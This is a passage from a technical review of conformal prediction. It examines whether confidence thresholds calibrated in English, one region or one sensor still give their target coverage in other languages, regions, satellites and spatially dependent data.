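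Rounding is also an unlikely cause. Jev and Luna return probabilities with two decimals, which turns small ones into zeros. When Šuppa and Kopčan rounded d1's more precise probabilities the same way, coverage changed by at most 1.2 points.

XNLI and MASSIVE differ in task, number of options and translation method. Two data sets are too few to tell which of these differences matters most.

### Thresholds that limit the error rate

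Šuppa and Kopčan also used the same English calibration examples to fit a confidence threshold that allowed a 5% error rate among admitted answers. The first six models had error rates of 2.3–5.1% on new English XNLI items, but 7.8–12.4% in German and French, even though both languages have plenty of web text. Kev-4B's error rate averaged 22.4% in the languages with little web text.

The share of decisions admitted also fell on XNLI, but not by enough to keep the error rate from rising. For Jev, the share fell from 63% in English to 37% in the languages with little web text, while the error rate among admitted decisions rose from 3.5% to 9.9%. Luna had no admitted decisions in English, so it had no English error rate to compare.

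On MASSIVE, most error rates stayed near or below the 5% target, and the main effect was a lower share of admitted decisions. Jev admitted 46.8% of English decisions but only 10.8% of Swahili ones. Error rates were also worst in Swahili, exceeding the target by 5.6 points for d1 and 9.9 points for Kev-4B.

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, got a much worse result for Jev on MASSIVE. Their English threshold, also set for 5% errors, held reliably in only 8 of 51 other locales (languages or regional varieties). The main reason is probably that they offered five options per request instead of 60, which made the task so easy that the threshold accepted over 99% of Jev's English answers, 96.2% of them correct. Since it filtered out almost nothing, any loss of accuracy in another language directly raised the error rate among accepted answers. The threshold held in exactly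 the locales where Jev's accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points.

Jev's probabilities were well calibrated in all of these locales, with an average calibration error of at most three percentage points. A developer who checked only that figure would have concluded that the English threshold was safe.

Du and colleagues found smaller losses across many tasks. A threshold that gave 95% accuracy among admitted English answers gave 92.6% on average in other languages and 90.0% in Tamil. Raising the threshold for Tamil could restore 95% accuracy, but the system would then admit only 60% of answers, compared with 85% in English. Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less reliably in Tamil, so the system has to reject more correct answers to avoid the wrong ones.

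Yao and colleagues fitted a threshold for Luna on English, aiming for an error rate of at most 5%, and tested it in 51 languages on MASSIVE and 15 on XNLI. On MASSIVE, the error rate exceeded 5% in 12 languages and was highest in Albanian, at 11%. These samples were very small, and the Albanian figure comes from 4 errors among 37 admitted requests. On XNLI, the error rate exceeded 5% in all 15 languages, including English, at 9%, and was highest in Turkish, at 29%.

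With so little data, fitting a threshold to each language's own examples did not solve the problem. On MASSIVE, each language had 83 examples for fitting, and the error rate still exceeded 5% in 17 of the 51 languages. On XNLI, only three languages had any threshold that met the target on the fitting examples, and all three missed it on new examples.

In a larger sample, Yao and colleagues accepted a threshold only if a statistical test showed, with 90% confidence, that its error rate was at most 5%. With 300 labelled examples per language, they found such a threshold in 63% of trials for Decision-1 and 55% for pplx-decider. For Luna, they found one in only 18% of trials, even with 500 examples.

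### A fixed threshold in 51 languages

In their main experiment, Yao and colleagues gave Luna, Decision-1 and pplx-decider 1,000 MASSIVE requests in each of 51 languages and applied a fixed threshold of 0.9. They wrote down their analysis plan beforehand. For all three models, the threshold admitted a smaller share of requests in each of the other 50 languages than in English. For Luna, it admitted 59% of requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. The error rate among admitted answers was at most 8.2% in every language.

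Many of the requests that the system passed to a person already had a correct answer. The share of all requests for which this happens is

accuracy − admitted share × (1 − error rate among admitted answers).

For Luna, this was 22% in English and 32% in Swahili. Luna was less accurate in Swahili (66%, against 78% in English), but it also passed on more of its correct answers.

Yao and colleagues therefore looked only at requests that a model answered correctly in both English and the other language. On average, the threshold still admitted the English version more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points depending on the model. They then tested several possible explanations:

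- **Lower accuracy outside English.** They recalculated the admitted shares as if 75% of answers were correct in every language. English still led by 6.9–9.0 points on average.
- **An unsuitable threshold.** With a separate threshold for each language, fitted to 5% errors, English's average lead in admitted share was 17.3–18.9 points.
- **Translated requests.** All the MASSIVE requests began in English, so they also tried 622 requests that speakers of 16 African languages had written, with human translations into English. Among requests answered correctly in both versions, the threshold admitted the English translation more often, by 25.0–33.4 points.
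- **English questions and options.** Translating the question and the option descriptions increased Luna's gap from 8.3 to 18.1 points. For the other two models, the gap changed by less than 3 points.

Training on all the languages seems to make a bigger difference. Yao and colleagues tested an older classifier already fine-tuned on MASSIVE in every language, and its gap was only 1.8 points. But it was overconfident, and in some languages up to 13.9% of its admitted answers were wrong. Its architecture also differs from the other models', so training may not be the only reason for the smaller gap.

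### Calibrating on all languages together or on each one

A developer with some labelled examples in every language can replace the English threshold with a pooled threshold or with one per language. Yao and colleagues compared the two for Luna, using prediction sets with a 90% coverage target. They randomly split the 150 MASSIVE requests in each language in half 200 times, using 75 per language for calibration each time.

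With the pooled threshold, coverage on MASSIVE averaged 91% across languages but was below the 90% target in 16 of the 51, with the lowest coverage, 84%, in Khmer. On XNLI, 7 of 15 languages were below the target. All 200 splits reuse the same 150 requests, so each language's MASSIVE coverage has a sampling error of about 2.4 points. Khmer's shortfall is probably real, but some languages at 88% or 89% may meet the target.

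With separate thresholds, coverage on MASSIVE rose to 91–96% in every language. The conformal formula gives average coverage of 69/76, or 90.8%, when there are 75 calibration examples and no ties. Luna's rounded probabilities create many ties, which probably explains why coverage was often higher.

The repair made many of the sets much less useful. If a system acts by itself only when a set contains a single answer, its admitted share is the share of single-answer sets. That share rose from 53% to 56% in English but fell from 27% to 7% in Swahili and from 22% to 5% in Javanese. The gap between English and the lowest language widened from 30 to 51 percentage points. Average set size reached 21.5 intents in one language, compared with 3.0 in English.

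Rounding caused part of this widening. In one split, 42 of the 51 thresholds admitted every intent with a probability of at least 0.01, so a set contained a single intent only if every other intent's probability rounded to zero. Yao and colleagues also tried a score that adds the probabilities of all intents ranked above the true one to a random fraction of the true intent's own probability. With that score, the lead widened only from 30 to 35 points.

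Prediction sets should be larger wherever a model is less accurate. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports coverage within 0.6 points of the target in both languages, for two models and several target levels. At 90% coverage, one of the models, Qwen, produced sets that contained on average 63% of the answer options in English and 78% in Arabic. Random sets would need 90% of the options to reach the same coverage, so the Arabic sets ruled out little. However, the exam questions differed between the two languages, and the Arabic ones may have been harder.

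### Translating inputs into English

A developer can also keep the English threshold and translate each request into English before passing it to the model. Yao and colleagues did this with a small language model for their 50,000 non-English MASSIVE requests. At the fixed threshold of 0.9, the shares of Swahili and Javanese requests admitted rose almost to the English level.

| Model | English | Swahili | Swahili, translated | Javanese | Javanese, translated |
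|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 59% | 36% | 58% | 27% | 57% |
| Decision-1 | 75% | 41% | 72% | 47% | 73% |
| pplx-decider | 78% | 48% | 76% | 55% | 76% |

Among requests answered correctly in both languages, the average gap fell from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4 points. Average accuracy in languages other than English also rose by about 2 to 5 points. Khmer benefited less than most languages and had the lowest admitted share after translation, at 45–60%.

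Some of the newly admitted answers were wrong. In Swahili, the error rate among admitted answers rose from 5.8% to 7.1% for Luna and from 4.0% to 6.1% for pplx-decider. When Yao and colleagues fitted a separate threshold for each language to allow 5% errors, the admitted share for English was still 6.7–13.7 points above that of the average language, compared with 17.3–18.9 points without translation.

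Results on MASSIVE could overstate the benefit of translation, because translating its requests into English may recover the original English sentences. Ignoring case and punctuation, 18.4% of the translations matched the originals exactly. But the gap shrank by about as much among the half of translations that least resembled the originals. Translation also helped with requests that people had written in Swahili, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. For these requests, the admitted share rose from 43–66% to 78–85%, depending on the model, and accuracy from 70–84% to 89–92%.

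Yao and colleagues tested translation only with confidence thresholds. Translation would probably also raise the coverage of prediction sets, because the models became more accurate and more confident with it, which usually gives the true answer a higher probability. But an English calibration set contains no translation errors, so the conformal guarantee would not apply to translated requests. To get the guarantee, the developer would have to calibrate on translated requests, which again requires labelled examples from each language.

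## Does a threshold calibrated in one region or on one sensor cover others?

A threshold calibrated in one region can give far less than its target coverage in another. When researchers used satellite images to estimate wealth, intervals designed for 90% coverage contained the true value as little as 60% of the time after the threshold was moved between urban and rural areas. Calibrating on many countries at once has worked better on average. There are hardly any direct measurements of coverage when a threshold is moved from one satellite to another.

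Regional comparisons are also harder to interpret than comparisons between languages. XNLI contains the same items in every language, but images from different regions show different places. The buildings, crops, surveyors and weather may all differ between regions, which makes it hard to tell why coverage differs.

### Land use in six world regions

Functional Map of the World (FMoW) is a collection of over a million satellite images from 249 countries and regions. Each image has one of 62 labels for land or building use, such as airport or crop field. The land-use task in WILDS comes from this collection.

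Yang and Jin sorted the 140,459 images from 2016 into Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe, Oceania and a small group called "Other". They trained one neural network on images from all six groups to extract visual features, then trained regional classifiers on those features. For each region, they calibrated prediction sets on that region's images alone, with a 90% coverage target, and tested the sets on every region. They repeated the calibration and testing on 100 random splits of the data.

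Sets built on the data-rich Americas (39% of the training images) and Europe (30%) under-covered other regions most severely. Yang and Jin suggest that plentiful data produce a classifier that fits its own region closely, so its sets are small and the threshold underestimates the classifier's uncertainty in other places, where building materials, city layouts and imaging conditions differ.

Sets calibrated on "Other" had better coverage in their worst region, though still below 90%. Their overall coverage was above 90%, but the sets were larger. According to Yang and Jin, the classifier performs poorly even on images from "Other", so calibration has to let many labels into the sets.

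The small number of "Other" images probably also enlarged the prediction sets. "Other" made up 0.05% of the training images, or about 26. If the remaining images had the same mix, each split had about 16 "Other" images for calibration and 22 for testing. With 9 to 18 calibration examples and a 90% target, the conformal formula sets the threshold at the largest calibration score. For 16 examples, average coverage is then 16/17, or about 94%, so the sets would be larger than necessary even with a good classifier.

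"Other" had only 22 test images per split, so each miss lowers its measured coverage by 4.5 points. Even if its true coverage were exactly 90%, about 38% of splits would show 86% or less, so a small shortfall in the worst region may be noise. But noise cannot explain severe under-coverage in several regions, because even Oceania, the next smallest group, had almost 1,000 test images per split.

### Urban and rural wealth

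PovertyMap pairs satellite images of places in Africa with a wealth index from household surveys. Yang and Jin used 7,535 locations surveyed between 2014 and 2016, 2,664 urban and 4,871 rural. They again trained a shared network and then separate urban and rural models. Each model predicted the average and spread of the wealth index at every location, and the intervals were wider where the predicted spread was larger.

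Intervals built from urban data fell short of 90% coverage in rural areas, and vice versa, with coverage as low as about 60%. Intervals from the rural data were short and had low coverage, even though there were almost twice as many rural locations as urban ones. Each split had roughly 1,100 rural locations for calibration, enough to bring the random variation in rural coverage below one percentage point. More rural data would only have made the estimate of the rural threshold more precise.

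Suppose the errors are normally distributed and the threshold gives 90% coverage in the source. Coverage in the target would fall to 60% if the errors there were almost twice as spread out, or if they had the same spread but the predictions were too high or too low by an average of 1.4 standard deviations. A model trained only on villages could easily have such a bias in cities.

Recalibrating on urban data would restore coverage in both cases, but in the second case the new intervals would be about 63% wider than if someone had first corrected the model's constant error.

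### Separating the model from the threshold

Yang and Jin's single-region tests changed the model and the threshold together. If prediction sets built with data from the Americas under-cover in Africa, the cause could be a classifier trained on images from the Americas, a threshold too strict for African images, or both. The tests are therefore more informative for a team that builds its whole system in one region than for a team that has a global model and lacks only local calibration data.

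The classifiers for the Americas and Europe each had their own final layer, but Africa, Asia, Oceania and "Other" shared one. The sets calibrated on "Other" therefore came from a classifier trained on four regions, which may be another reason they transferred better.

To isolate the effect of the calibration region, researchers would have to keep one model and change only that region, as Šuppa and Kopčan did with English and other languages. Calibrating on all regions together does not isolate this effect either. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) reports 88.6% overall coverage on FMoW, at a 90% target, for a method that gives more weight to similar calibration images. Asia and Europe were the harder regions.

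### Conformal maps of land cover and tree height

Conformal prediction is fairly new in Earth observation, the study of the planet with satellites and other remote sensors. Singh, Moncrieff and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for probabilistic machine learning in earth observation using conformal prediction*, reviewed 87 data sets that others had produced with machine learning and shared on Google Earth Engine, a cloud platform for satellite data. Only 17 included any estimate of uncertainty. The team then wrote conformal prediction software for the platform and tried it on three maps.

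Their map of tree height in Africa used conformalised quantile regression, a method that lets the width of the interval vary from place to place. For a 90% interval, a model first estimates the 5th and 95th percentiles of the answer at each location, q₅ and q₉₅. The nonconformity score of a true answer y is

s = max(q₅ − y, y − q₉₅).

The score is positive if y lies outside the model's interval and negative if it lies inside. Calibration finds the threshold in the usual way and moves both ends of every interval outwards by the threshold, or inwards if it is negative. If the model predicts 10 to 16 metres and the threshold is 2 metres, the final interval is 8 to 18 metres.

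The true heights came from GEDI, a laser instrument in space that measures vegetation in patches 25 metres across. The model predicted these heights from ordinary satellite images. Singh and colleagues randomly assigned whole countries to training, calibration or testing, so no test country supplied training or calibration data. With a 95% target, the intervals contained the measured height at 95.15% of more than 31 million test points and averaged 9.28 metres wide.

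This result is encouraging evidence for calibrating elsewhere, and the test used the same model throughout. The random assignment of countries probably helped. Randomly assigned countries are exchangeable with each other, even though points in Gabon and Namibia have different distributions, so average coverage over many random assignments should be close to the target. This argument doesn't apply when the calibration countries are the ones with the most surveys.

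The 95.15% also pools all the test countries, so coverage could be low in some of them, and another random draw could have given a different average. The result is therefore weaker evidence for someone who needs a map of one country than they might expect from the number of test points.

A second map used Dynamic World, Google's global land-cover product, which assigns each pixel to one of nine classes. Singh and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of 409 labelled images from around the world to calibration and the rest to testing. They noted that the resulting threshold can be used on any new scene if the scene's scores are exchangeable with the calibration scores. They also suggested publishing such thresholds so that users would not have to do their own calibration.

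The random split supports using a published global threshold only for scenes drawn from the same worldwide mixture, not for a map of semi-desert alone. Singh and colleagues warned that coverage may fall below the target when the atmosphere, land use or climate changes, and that the map would then need recalibration.

The third map, of invasive trees in South Africa's Western Cape, used fewer than 1,500 labelled points. Its sets had 92% coverage at a 90% target and contained 1.53 classes on average. All the points were on natural land, and uncertainty was higher on farms and in towns. The tree-height map's intervals also widened over salt pans and along the seams between images. This widening is a useful warning, but it does not show that the larger sets or wider intervals contain the truth often enough.

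### Wealth maps across Africa

In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) used survey data from roughly 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries, collected between about 1990 and 2020. They measured household wealth on an index from 0 (owns none of the listed assets) to 100 (owns all of them). Their model estimated each neighbourhood's average score from a series of satellite images and night-time light readings of the surrounding area.

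The model explained three quarters of the variation in wealth (R² = 0.75), near the top of the range of 0.56 to 0.76 in eight earlier studies. The 90% intervals were still wide, with a median width of 28.7 points. An interval of that width centred on the average neighbourhood runs from 18.1 to 46.8 and contains almost 40% of all neighbourhoods. Households at the lower end have basic floors and few durable goods, while those at the upper end have televisions and refrigerators.

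An R² of 0.75 is compatible with such wide intervals because it leaves a quarter of the variance in wealth unexplained. The standard deviation of the errors is therefore half that of wealth, since the square root of a quarter is a half. If the errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval is 3.29 error standard deviations wide, or about 1.6 standard deviations of wealth.

The width of the intervals limits what a programme can do with the map. In one test, Pettersson and colleagues classified neighbourhoods as above or below a poverty line of 20 points only if the whole interval lay on one side. With standard 95% conformal intervals, they could classify only 34% of neighbourhoods. Calibrating separately for neighbourhoods above and below the line raised this to 69%, with an error rate of 5% on each side.

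In Pettersson and colleagues' study, the model's own 90% intervals contained the true value for only 79.5% of neighbourhoods. After conformal calibration, coverage was 90.0%. The meaning of this result depends on how they divided the data. They made five folds and, in each round, used three for training, one for calibration and one for testing. Each image covers a square 6.72 km wide, with a diagonal of about 9.5 km, so they kept neighbourhoods in different folds at least 9.5 km apart. This meant discarding some neighbourhoods, which left 67,829.

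No test image therefore overlapped a training or calibration image. But Pettersson and colleagues spread each country's neighbourhoods as evenly as possible over the five folds, so the 90.0% is an average over new neighbourhoods in countries that also supplied training and calibration data.

Pettersson and colleagues held out whole countries when they simulated an aid programme. For each of 17 countries with surveys completed after 2020, they trained the model only on other countries. The programme aimed to reach the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods. It excluded neighbourhoods that the model confidently placed above the poverty line, paid those that the model confidently placed below it, and sent surveyors to the rest.

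On average, this approach delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood than surveying everybody or paying everybody. Pettersson and colleagues limited the share of eligible neighbourhoods left without aid, and the advantage held at every limit they tried, from 0 to 30%. However, they did not report how often the intervals contained the true wealth in the held-out countries.

Pettersson and colleagues also published a 2021 wealth map, with intervals, for all populated parts of the continent. They call the intervals descriptive because nobody has established their coverage. The calibration neighbourhoods come from older surveys that deliberately shifted the coordinates, so these neighbourhoods are not exchangeable with the cells of the 2021 map. The researchers recommend a small, recent calibration survey in any new area a programme expands to.

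The good result for tree height in unseen African countries is not a strong reason to skip that survey, because a metal roof can indicate different levels of wealth in different countries, whereas trees of the same height may look much alike on both sides of a border.

### How a new sensor changes the errors

A change of sensor can alter coverage even when the ground stays the same. Satellites measure light in bands of wavelengths, and two sensors' "red" or "near-infrared" bands may span slightly different ranges, so that the same leaf produces different readings. A new sensor may also lack a band that the model relies on.

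Resolution matters because each pixel averages everything inside it. A Landsat pixel is 30 metres wide and covers the same ground as nine 10-metre pixels from Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission. A narrow field may fill several Sentinel-2 pixels but share every Landsat pixel with its neighbours. The wealth model takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, which are 6.72 km across at Landsat's resolution but 2.24 km across at 10 metres. The finer images would cover one ninth of the area, and every building in them would appear three times as wide.

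The viewing angle changes the length of shadows and which sides of a building are visible. Sensors also differ in noise and develop faults. Singh and colleagues mention problems with Landsat 8's thermal readings and gaps in Landsat 7's images. Yadav, Nascetti and Ban (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for EO Regression Tasks*, add that signals can saturate at high values. In very dense or tall forest, the reading stops rising with tree height, so the model can no longer distinguish tall forest from very tall forest.

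These changes affect nonconformity scores in different ways. Random noise makes the errors vary more, while a shifted band can push them all in one direction. A sensor that saturates early may give the same errors as the old one in short forest but much larger ones in tall forest.

Measured coverage also depends on the accuracy of the instrument that recorded the reference values. In Yadav and colleagues' data on building heights, the reference measurements were accurate to about 7 cm in Estonia, 15 cm in the Netherlands, 50 cm in Switzerland and 1 metre in Germany. A nonconformity score compares the prediction with the recorded height, which includes measurement error. Even if a model were equally accurate in all four countries, its scores would tend to be higher in Germany, and a threshold calibrated in Estonia would appear to have lower coverage in Germany.

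### Measured coverage on new cameras, scanners and gas sensors

The closest direct evidence on sensors comes from camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) tests split conformal prediction at new camera locations, using the iWildCam data set of 203,029 camera-trap photographs. Each method used photographs from 20 familiar and 20 new locations, with a target coverage of 80%. Over 30 trials, the average coverage of ordinary split conformal prediction was significantly below the target.

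In *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025), the most efficient prediction sets that restored 90% coverage at new cameras on iWildCam contained about 7 of the 182 possible classes. Sets of this size rule out most animals but leave too many for automatic counting.

Neither test isolates the effect of the camera, because a new location also changes the lighting, camera angle, background and animals, so the mix of correct answers shifts along with the images. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) covers camera traps, FMoW and tissue scans from several hospitals. In all three, two methods designed for unfamiliar conditions had higher coverage than the alternatives, but the sensor was again only one of several things that changed.

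Medical imaging has the same problem. *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography* (2022) tested models that rated breast density on four levels, using images from a second hospital. Several models fell much further short of the 95% coverage target on these images, even though their prediction sets were larger and more of them contained all four levels. The hospitals may have differed in their patients and in the doctors who supplied the ratings, as well as in their scanners.

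Brain scanners differ in magnetic field strength, from 1.5 to 7 tesla, and in the imaging sequences that manufacturers provide. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) cites these differences to argue that data from several hospitals violate exchangeability. The argument is reasonable but does not rest on measured coverage.

Coverage can also fall when the type of sensor stays the same. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) studies cheap air-quality sensors whose readings help to predict what a more accurate reference instrument would measure. The method adapts the prediction intervals to a new population without new reference measurements, assuming that the relation between the pollutant and the cheap sensor's reading stays the same. Under artificial shifts in the data, the method improved coverage but made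 the intervals longer. When the shift was from spring to autumn, or from one year to the next, coverage was well below the target. The sensors may have aged, or the weather may have affected them in ways not seen during calibration.

A clean test would use images of the same scene from several sensors and keep the labels fixed. *SCORPION* (2025), a collection of tissue images, has this design. It contains 480 regions from 48 slides, each scanned on five different scanners and aligned, for a total of 2,400 images. If someone calibrated on one scanner and tested on the other four, any loss of coverage would come from the scanner or from imperfect alignment. The collection was built to test whether models give consistent results across scanners, so it does not report coverage. Images from two satellites that pass over the same fields on the same day could provide a similar test.

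### Accuracy and confidence of satellite models

Most research on switching between satellites measures accuracy. In *EarthShift*, Doerksen and Kerner (2026) compared models for satellite data on pairs of data sets that differed in region, sensor, period or data provider. No model was the most robust to every kind of change. When they retrained all of each model's parameters for the task, each of the top three models came first for one or two kinds of change. A model that transfers well between regions may therefore transfer less well between sensors.

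As with the translated XNLI items, coverage depends on whether confidence falls when accuracy does. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 papers that introduce satellite models and found none that checked whether the model's probabilities match observed frequencies. In these papers, "calibration" refers to adjusting the sensor's readings.

Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 pretrained models on four classification and five segmentation data sets, and simulated clouds and other image degradation at increasing strength. All the models became less accurate and more overconfident. On two data sets of ordinary colour images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 2 percentage points on clean images. At the third level of cloud, the gap was larger for models pretrained on satellite or aerial images (44 points) than for models pretrained on everyday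 photographs (25 points).

Two standard corrections, rescaling the probabilities and averaging several models, did not counteract the growing overconfidence. A third roughly halved the gap under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but almost every image still passed a confidence threshold. A conformal threshold calibrated on clean images would probably fail too, because the models assigned high confidence to wrong labels. Prediction sets containing only the model's top label would have 15% coverage, whatever the target was on clean images.

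These tests used the same scenes with simulated damage, which Lehmann and colleagues call a "near" shift; a different sensor or region is a "far" shift. Given the results, it is risky to assume that a threshold will carry over to a new satellite, but the tests did not measure conformal coverage, so they don't show how much would be lost.

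## How does spatial dependence weaken the guarantee?

A model's errors tend to be similar at neighbouring places, which statisticians call spatial dependence. If the model overestimates the height of one stand of trees, it will probably overestimate the next stand too, because the same soil, species and weather affect both. Spatial dependence can lower coverage even within one region and with one sensor, but it doesn't break the guarantee by itself. Whether the guarantee holds depends largely on how people chose the calibration sites and where they use the map.

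### Randomly chosen sites

Mao, Martin and Reich (2020) proved in *Valid model-free spatial prediction* that sites drawn independently from the same distribution give exchangeable data, however strongly neighbouring values are correlated. If air pollution across a country is treated as one fixed surface, measurements taken at random points on it are i.i.d. Across all possible surfaces the measurements are dependent, since one high reading suggests that the surface is high in general, but every order of the measurements remains equally likely. The rank argument therefore applies as long as the new site is drawn in the same way.

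Spatial dependence makes the threshold less stable because errors at neighbouring sites are partly redundant. Sen and Saha (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening*, simulated randomly scattered sites and found that ordinary conformal intervals kept about 90% coverage, but under strong dependence their width varied up to 2.5 times as much between data sets as it would with independent errors.

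Misses also tend to happen together. In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting*, Mariya (2026) tested 90% intervals for temperature on a global grid of 2,048 cells. With a separate threshold for each cell, average coverage over three years was close to 90%. But the variance of the share of cells covered on a given day was roughly 3 to 10 times what it would be if the cells were independent, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points instead of 0.7. Most of the excess came from days with large errors across much of the globe. Daily coverage would probably vary more on a map of one country, which has room for fewer separate weather systems.

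### Clustered sites and distant targets

Most monitoring networks have sites clustered near cities and roads, so they are not random samples. Errors may then be larger at a new site simply because it is far from the training data. This is a shift in the scores like those described earlier.

Coverage can fall even when every site has the same distribution of errors. Sen and Saha simulated 100 labelled sites in two distant clusters, with the new site in one of them. When all the calibration sites were in the other cluster, ordinary conformal intervals had less than 90% coverage. Calibration errors within a cluster tend to be large together or small together, while the new error is almost independent of them. If the calibration errors are small, the new one probably exceeds nearly all of them and the interval misses the true value. If they are large, the interval is wider than necessary. The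 new error therefore ranks too often at the very top or bottom among the calibration errors. The extra low ranks don't make up for the extra high ones, because most of the low ranks replace middle ranks that the interval would have covered anyway.

### A worked example

Suppose a measured quantity differs from the value estimated from the satellite image alone by a regional effect plus local noise. The effect and the noise are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The regional effect is the same everywhere in a region and independent between regions. A flexible model with many training sites in a region learns that region's effect, for example from the coordinates.

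A random split puts sites from every region into both the training and the calibration set. At the calibration sites, the model's predictions already include the regional effect, so the errors are only local noise. Their standard deviation is 1, and the threshold for 90% coverage is 1.645.

In a new region, the error is the regional effect plus the noise. Its variance is 2 and its standard deviation is 1.414, so with Z for a standard normal variable,

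coverage = P(|Z| ≤ 1.645/1.414) = P(|Z| ≤ 1.163) ≈ 75.5%.

The coverage guarantee is an average over new regions. Coverage is 90% in a region with a regional effect of 0, 74% with an effect of 1 and 36% with an effect of 2. Where the effect is large, nearly all the misses are in the same direction, so averaging the predictions over the region would not cancel them out.

One fix is to train on some regions and calibrate on others. The calibration errors would then include regional effects, and with enough regions the threshold would approach 2.326. That threshold gives 90% coverage on average over new regions, provided they resemble the calibration regions, but the intervals are 41% wider.

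The new threshold is also much less certain, because all the sites in a region share one effect. With 100 sites in each of ten calibration regions, the 1,000 scores determine the threshold only about as precisely as 59 independent scores would. More sites in the same ten regions could raise this to at most 62, so surveying more regions is much better than surveying the same ones more thoroughly.

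### Random and blocked splits

A random split tests the intervals near existing sites, while a split by whole regions tests them in new regions. In the example, the threshold of 2.326 would give 98% coverage in regions the model has learned, so the intervals there would be wider than necessary. If learned and new regions each made up half the map, a threshold of 2.01 would give 90% coverage overall, with about 96% in the learned regions and 84% in the new ones.

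Environmental scientists have long argued about the same choice when measuring the accuracy of maps, and *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) reviews the debate. Many researchers use cross-validation, in which they hold out each part of the data in turn and test a model trained on the rest. The parts can be random samples or spatial blocks. For a global map of nematodes (soil worms), R² was 0.46 with random parts and 0.19 with a spatial split. For a map of forest biomass in central Africa, R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the evaluation method.

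Critics of random splits argue that the test sites are too close to the training sites. Wadoux and colleagues objected in 2021 that blocking tests the model far from any training data, even when the real task is only to fill in the map between sites. They recommended testing on a random sample of the mapped area instead.

Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated and extended the simulation behind that objection, using forest biomass in the Amazon basin. When the sites were spread at random, random splits estimated the errors accurately and blocked splits overestimated them. Random splits underestimated the errors when the sites were clustered. When the map covered an entirely new area, even blocked splits underestimated the errors, because the new area had conditions that appeared nowhere in the data.

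Blocks can also be too large. In the simulations of *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023), cross-validation with only two blocks overestimated the errors because it left too little data for training.

Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend splitting the data to reflect how far the points on the map are from the training sites. One method measures the distance from each point to its nearest training site, then groups the sites so that the distances between test and training sites have a similar distribution. In their simulation, this gave reliable error estimates for every arrangement of sites except the one that required predictions for an entirely new area.

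These studies measured prediction error, not coverage, but the same reasoning applies to calibration. Scores from a distance-matched split should be about the right size for the map. The conformal guarantee still would not hold, because one site can be harder to predict than another at the same distance from the training data. Leaving a gap between training and test sites, as the wealth-mapping study did, is also not enough for the guarantee if the model has already learned the regional effect.

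### Calibrating on neighbouring sites

When the sites are fixed, Mao and colleagues suggest calibrating only on those nearest to the new site. They assume each value combines a smooth spatial process with noise that is independent between sites. In a small enough neighbourhood, the smooth part hardly changes, so the values differ almost entirely because of noise and are approximately exchangeable. Coverage approaches the target as the sites become denser around the new one.

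This requires a lot of data, because a 90% target needs at least nine neighbours, all close enough for the smooth part to be nearly constant. The result does not cover regions without sites.

Mao and colleagues used 1.7 million measurements of forest canopy height to test a version of conformal prediction that gives nearer sites more weight. They compared it with kriging, a standard method that predicts a value from nearby measurements by assuming how strongly values at different sites vary together. At 10,000 randomly chosen test sites, the conformal intervals had 89.2% coverage against a 90% target, while kriging's intervals had 96.7% coverage and were almost twice as wide. Kriging's misses were concentrated in areas where canopy height varied a lot, while the conformal misses were spread evenly.

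Conformal calibration also protected against errors in the assumed covariance. In one simulation, Mao and colleagues changed the covariance parameters one at a time, each by half its true value. Kriging's coverage ranged from 83% to 95%, while conformal coverage stayed at 89.7%. This simulation and the canopy test had measurements close to every test site, so they don't show how the methods would perform far from any data.

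*Spatial Conformal Inference through Localized Quantile Regression* (Jiang and Xie, 2023) trains a second model to predict the quantiles of the error at a site from the errors at its neighbours. If the neighbouring predictions were all too low, for example, the interval can shift upwards. Instead of exchangeable data, the method requires stationary errors, whose joint distribution stays the same if all the sites move by the same distance in the same direction. The dependence between errors must also fade with distance.

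Under these and some technical conditions, Jiang and Xie bound the difference between actual and target coverage. The bound shrinks to zero as the calibration set grows, if the first model's predictions also become accurate enough. But it is too loose to guarantee anything for calibration sets of realistic size. Even with a million calibration sites, a perfect model and no dependence at all, the bound is above 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities.

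On measurements of mobile internet performance, the method had 92.6% coverage in New Mexico and 90.6% in Georgia, with intervals about a fifth narrower than those of the best alternative. Jiang and Xie split the data at random within each state, and conformal intervals with equal weights also had close to 90% coverage (90.1% and 89.2%), as the theorem about random sites predicts. Using the neighbours' errors therefore mainly narrowed the intervals. The experiment did not test stationarity between states.

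### Sequential whitening

Sen and Saha remove the dependence from the scores before calibrating. They use an assumed covariance, estimated from the training errors, and process the calibration sites one at a time:

1. Predict the error at the next site from the training errors and the errors at all earlier calibration sites.
2. Subtract this prediction from the actual error, and divide by the standard deviation that the covariance implies for the remainder. The absolute value is the nonconformity score.
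3. After the last calibration site, find the threshold q in the usual way.
4. Predict the error at the new site from all the training and calibration errors. Add this to the model's prediction to get the centre of the interval, which extends q predictive standard deviations to either side.

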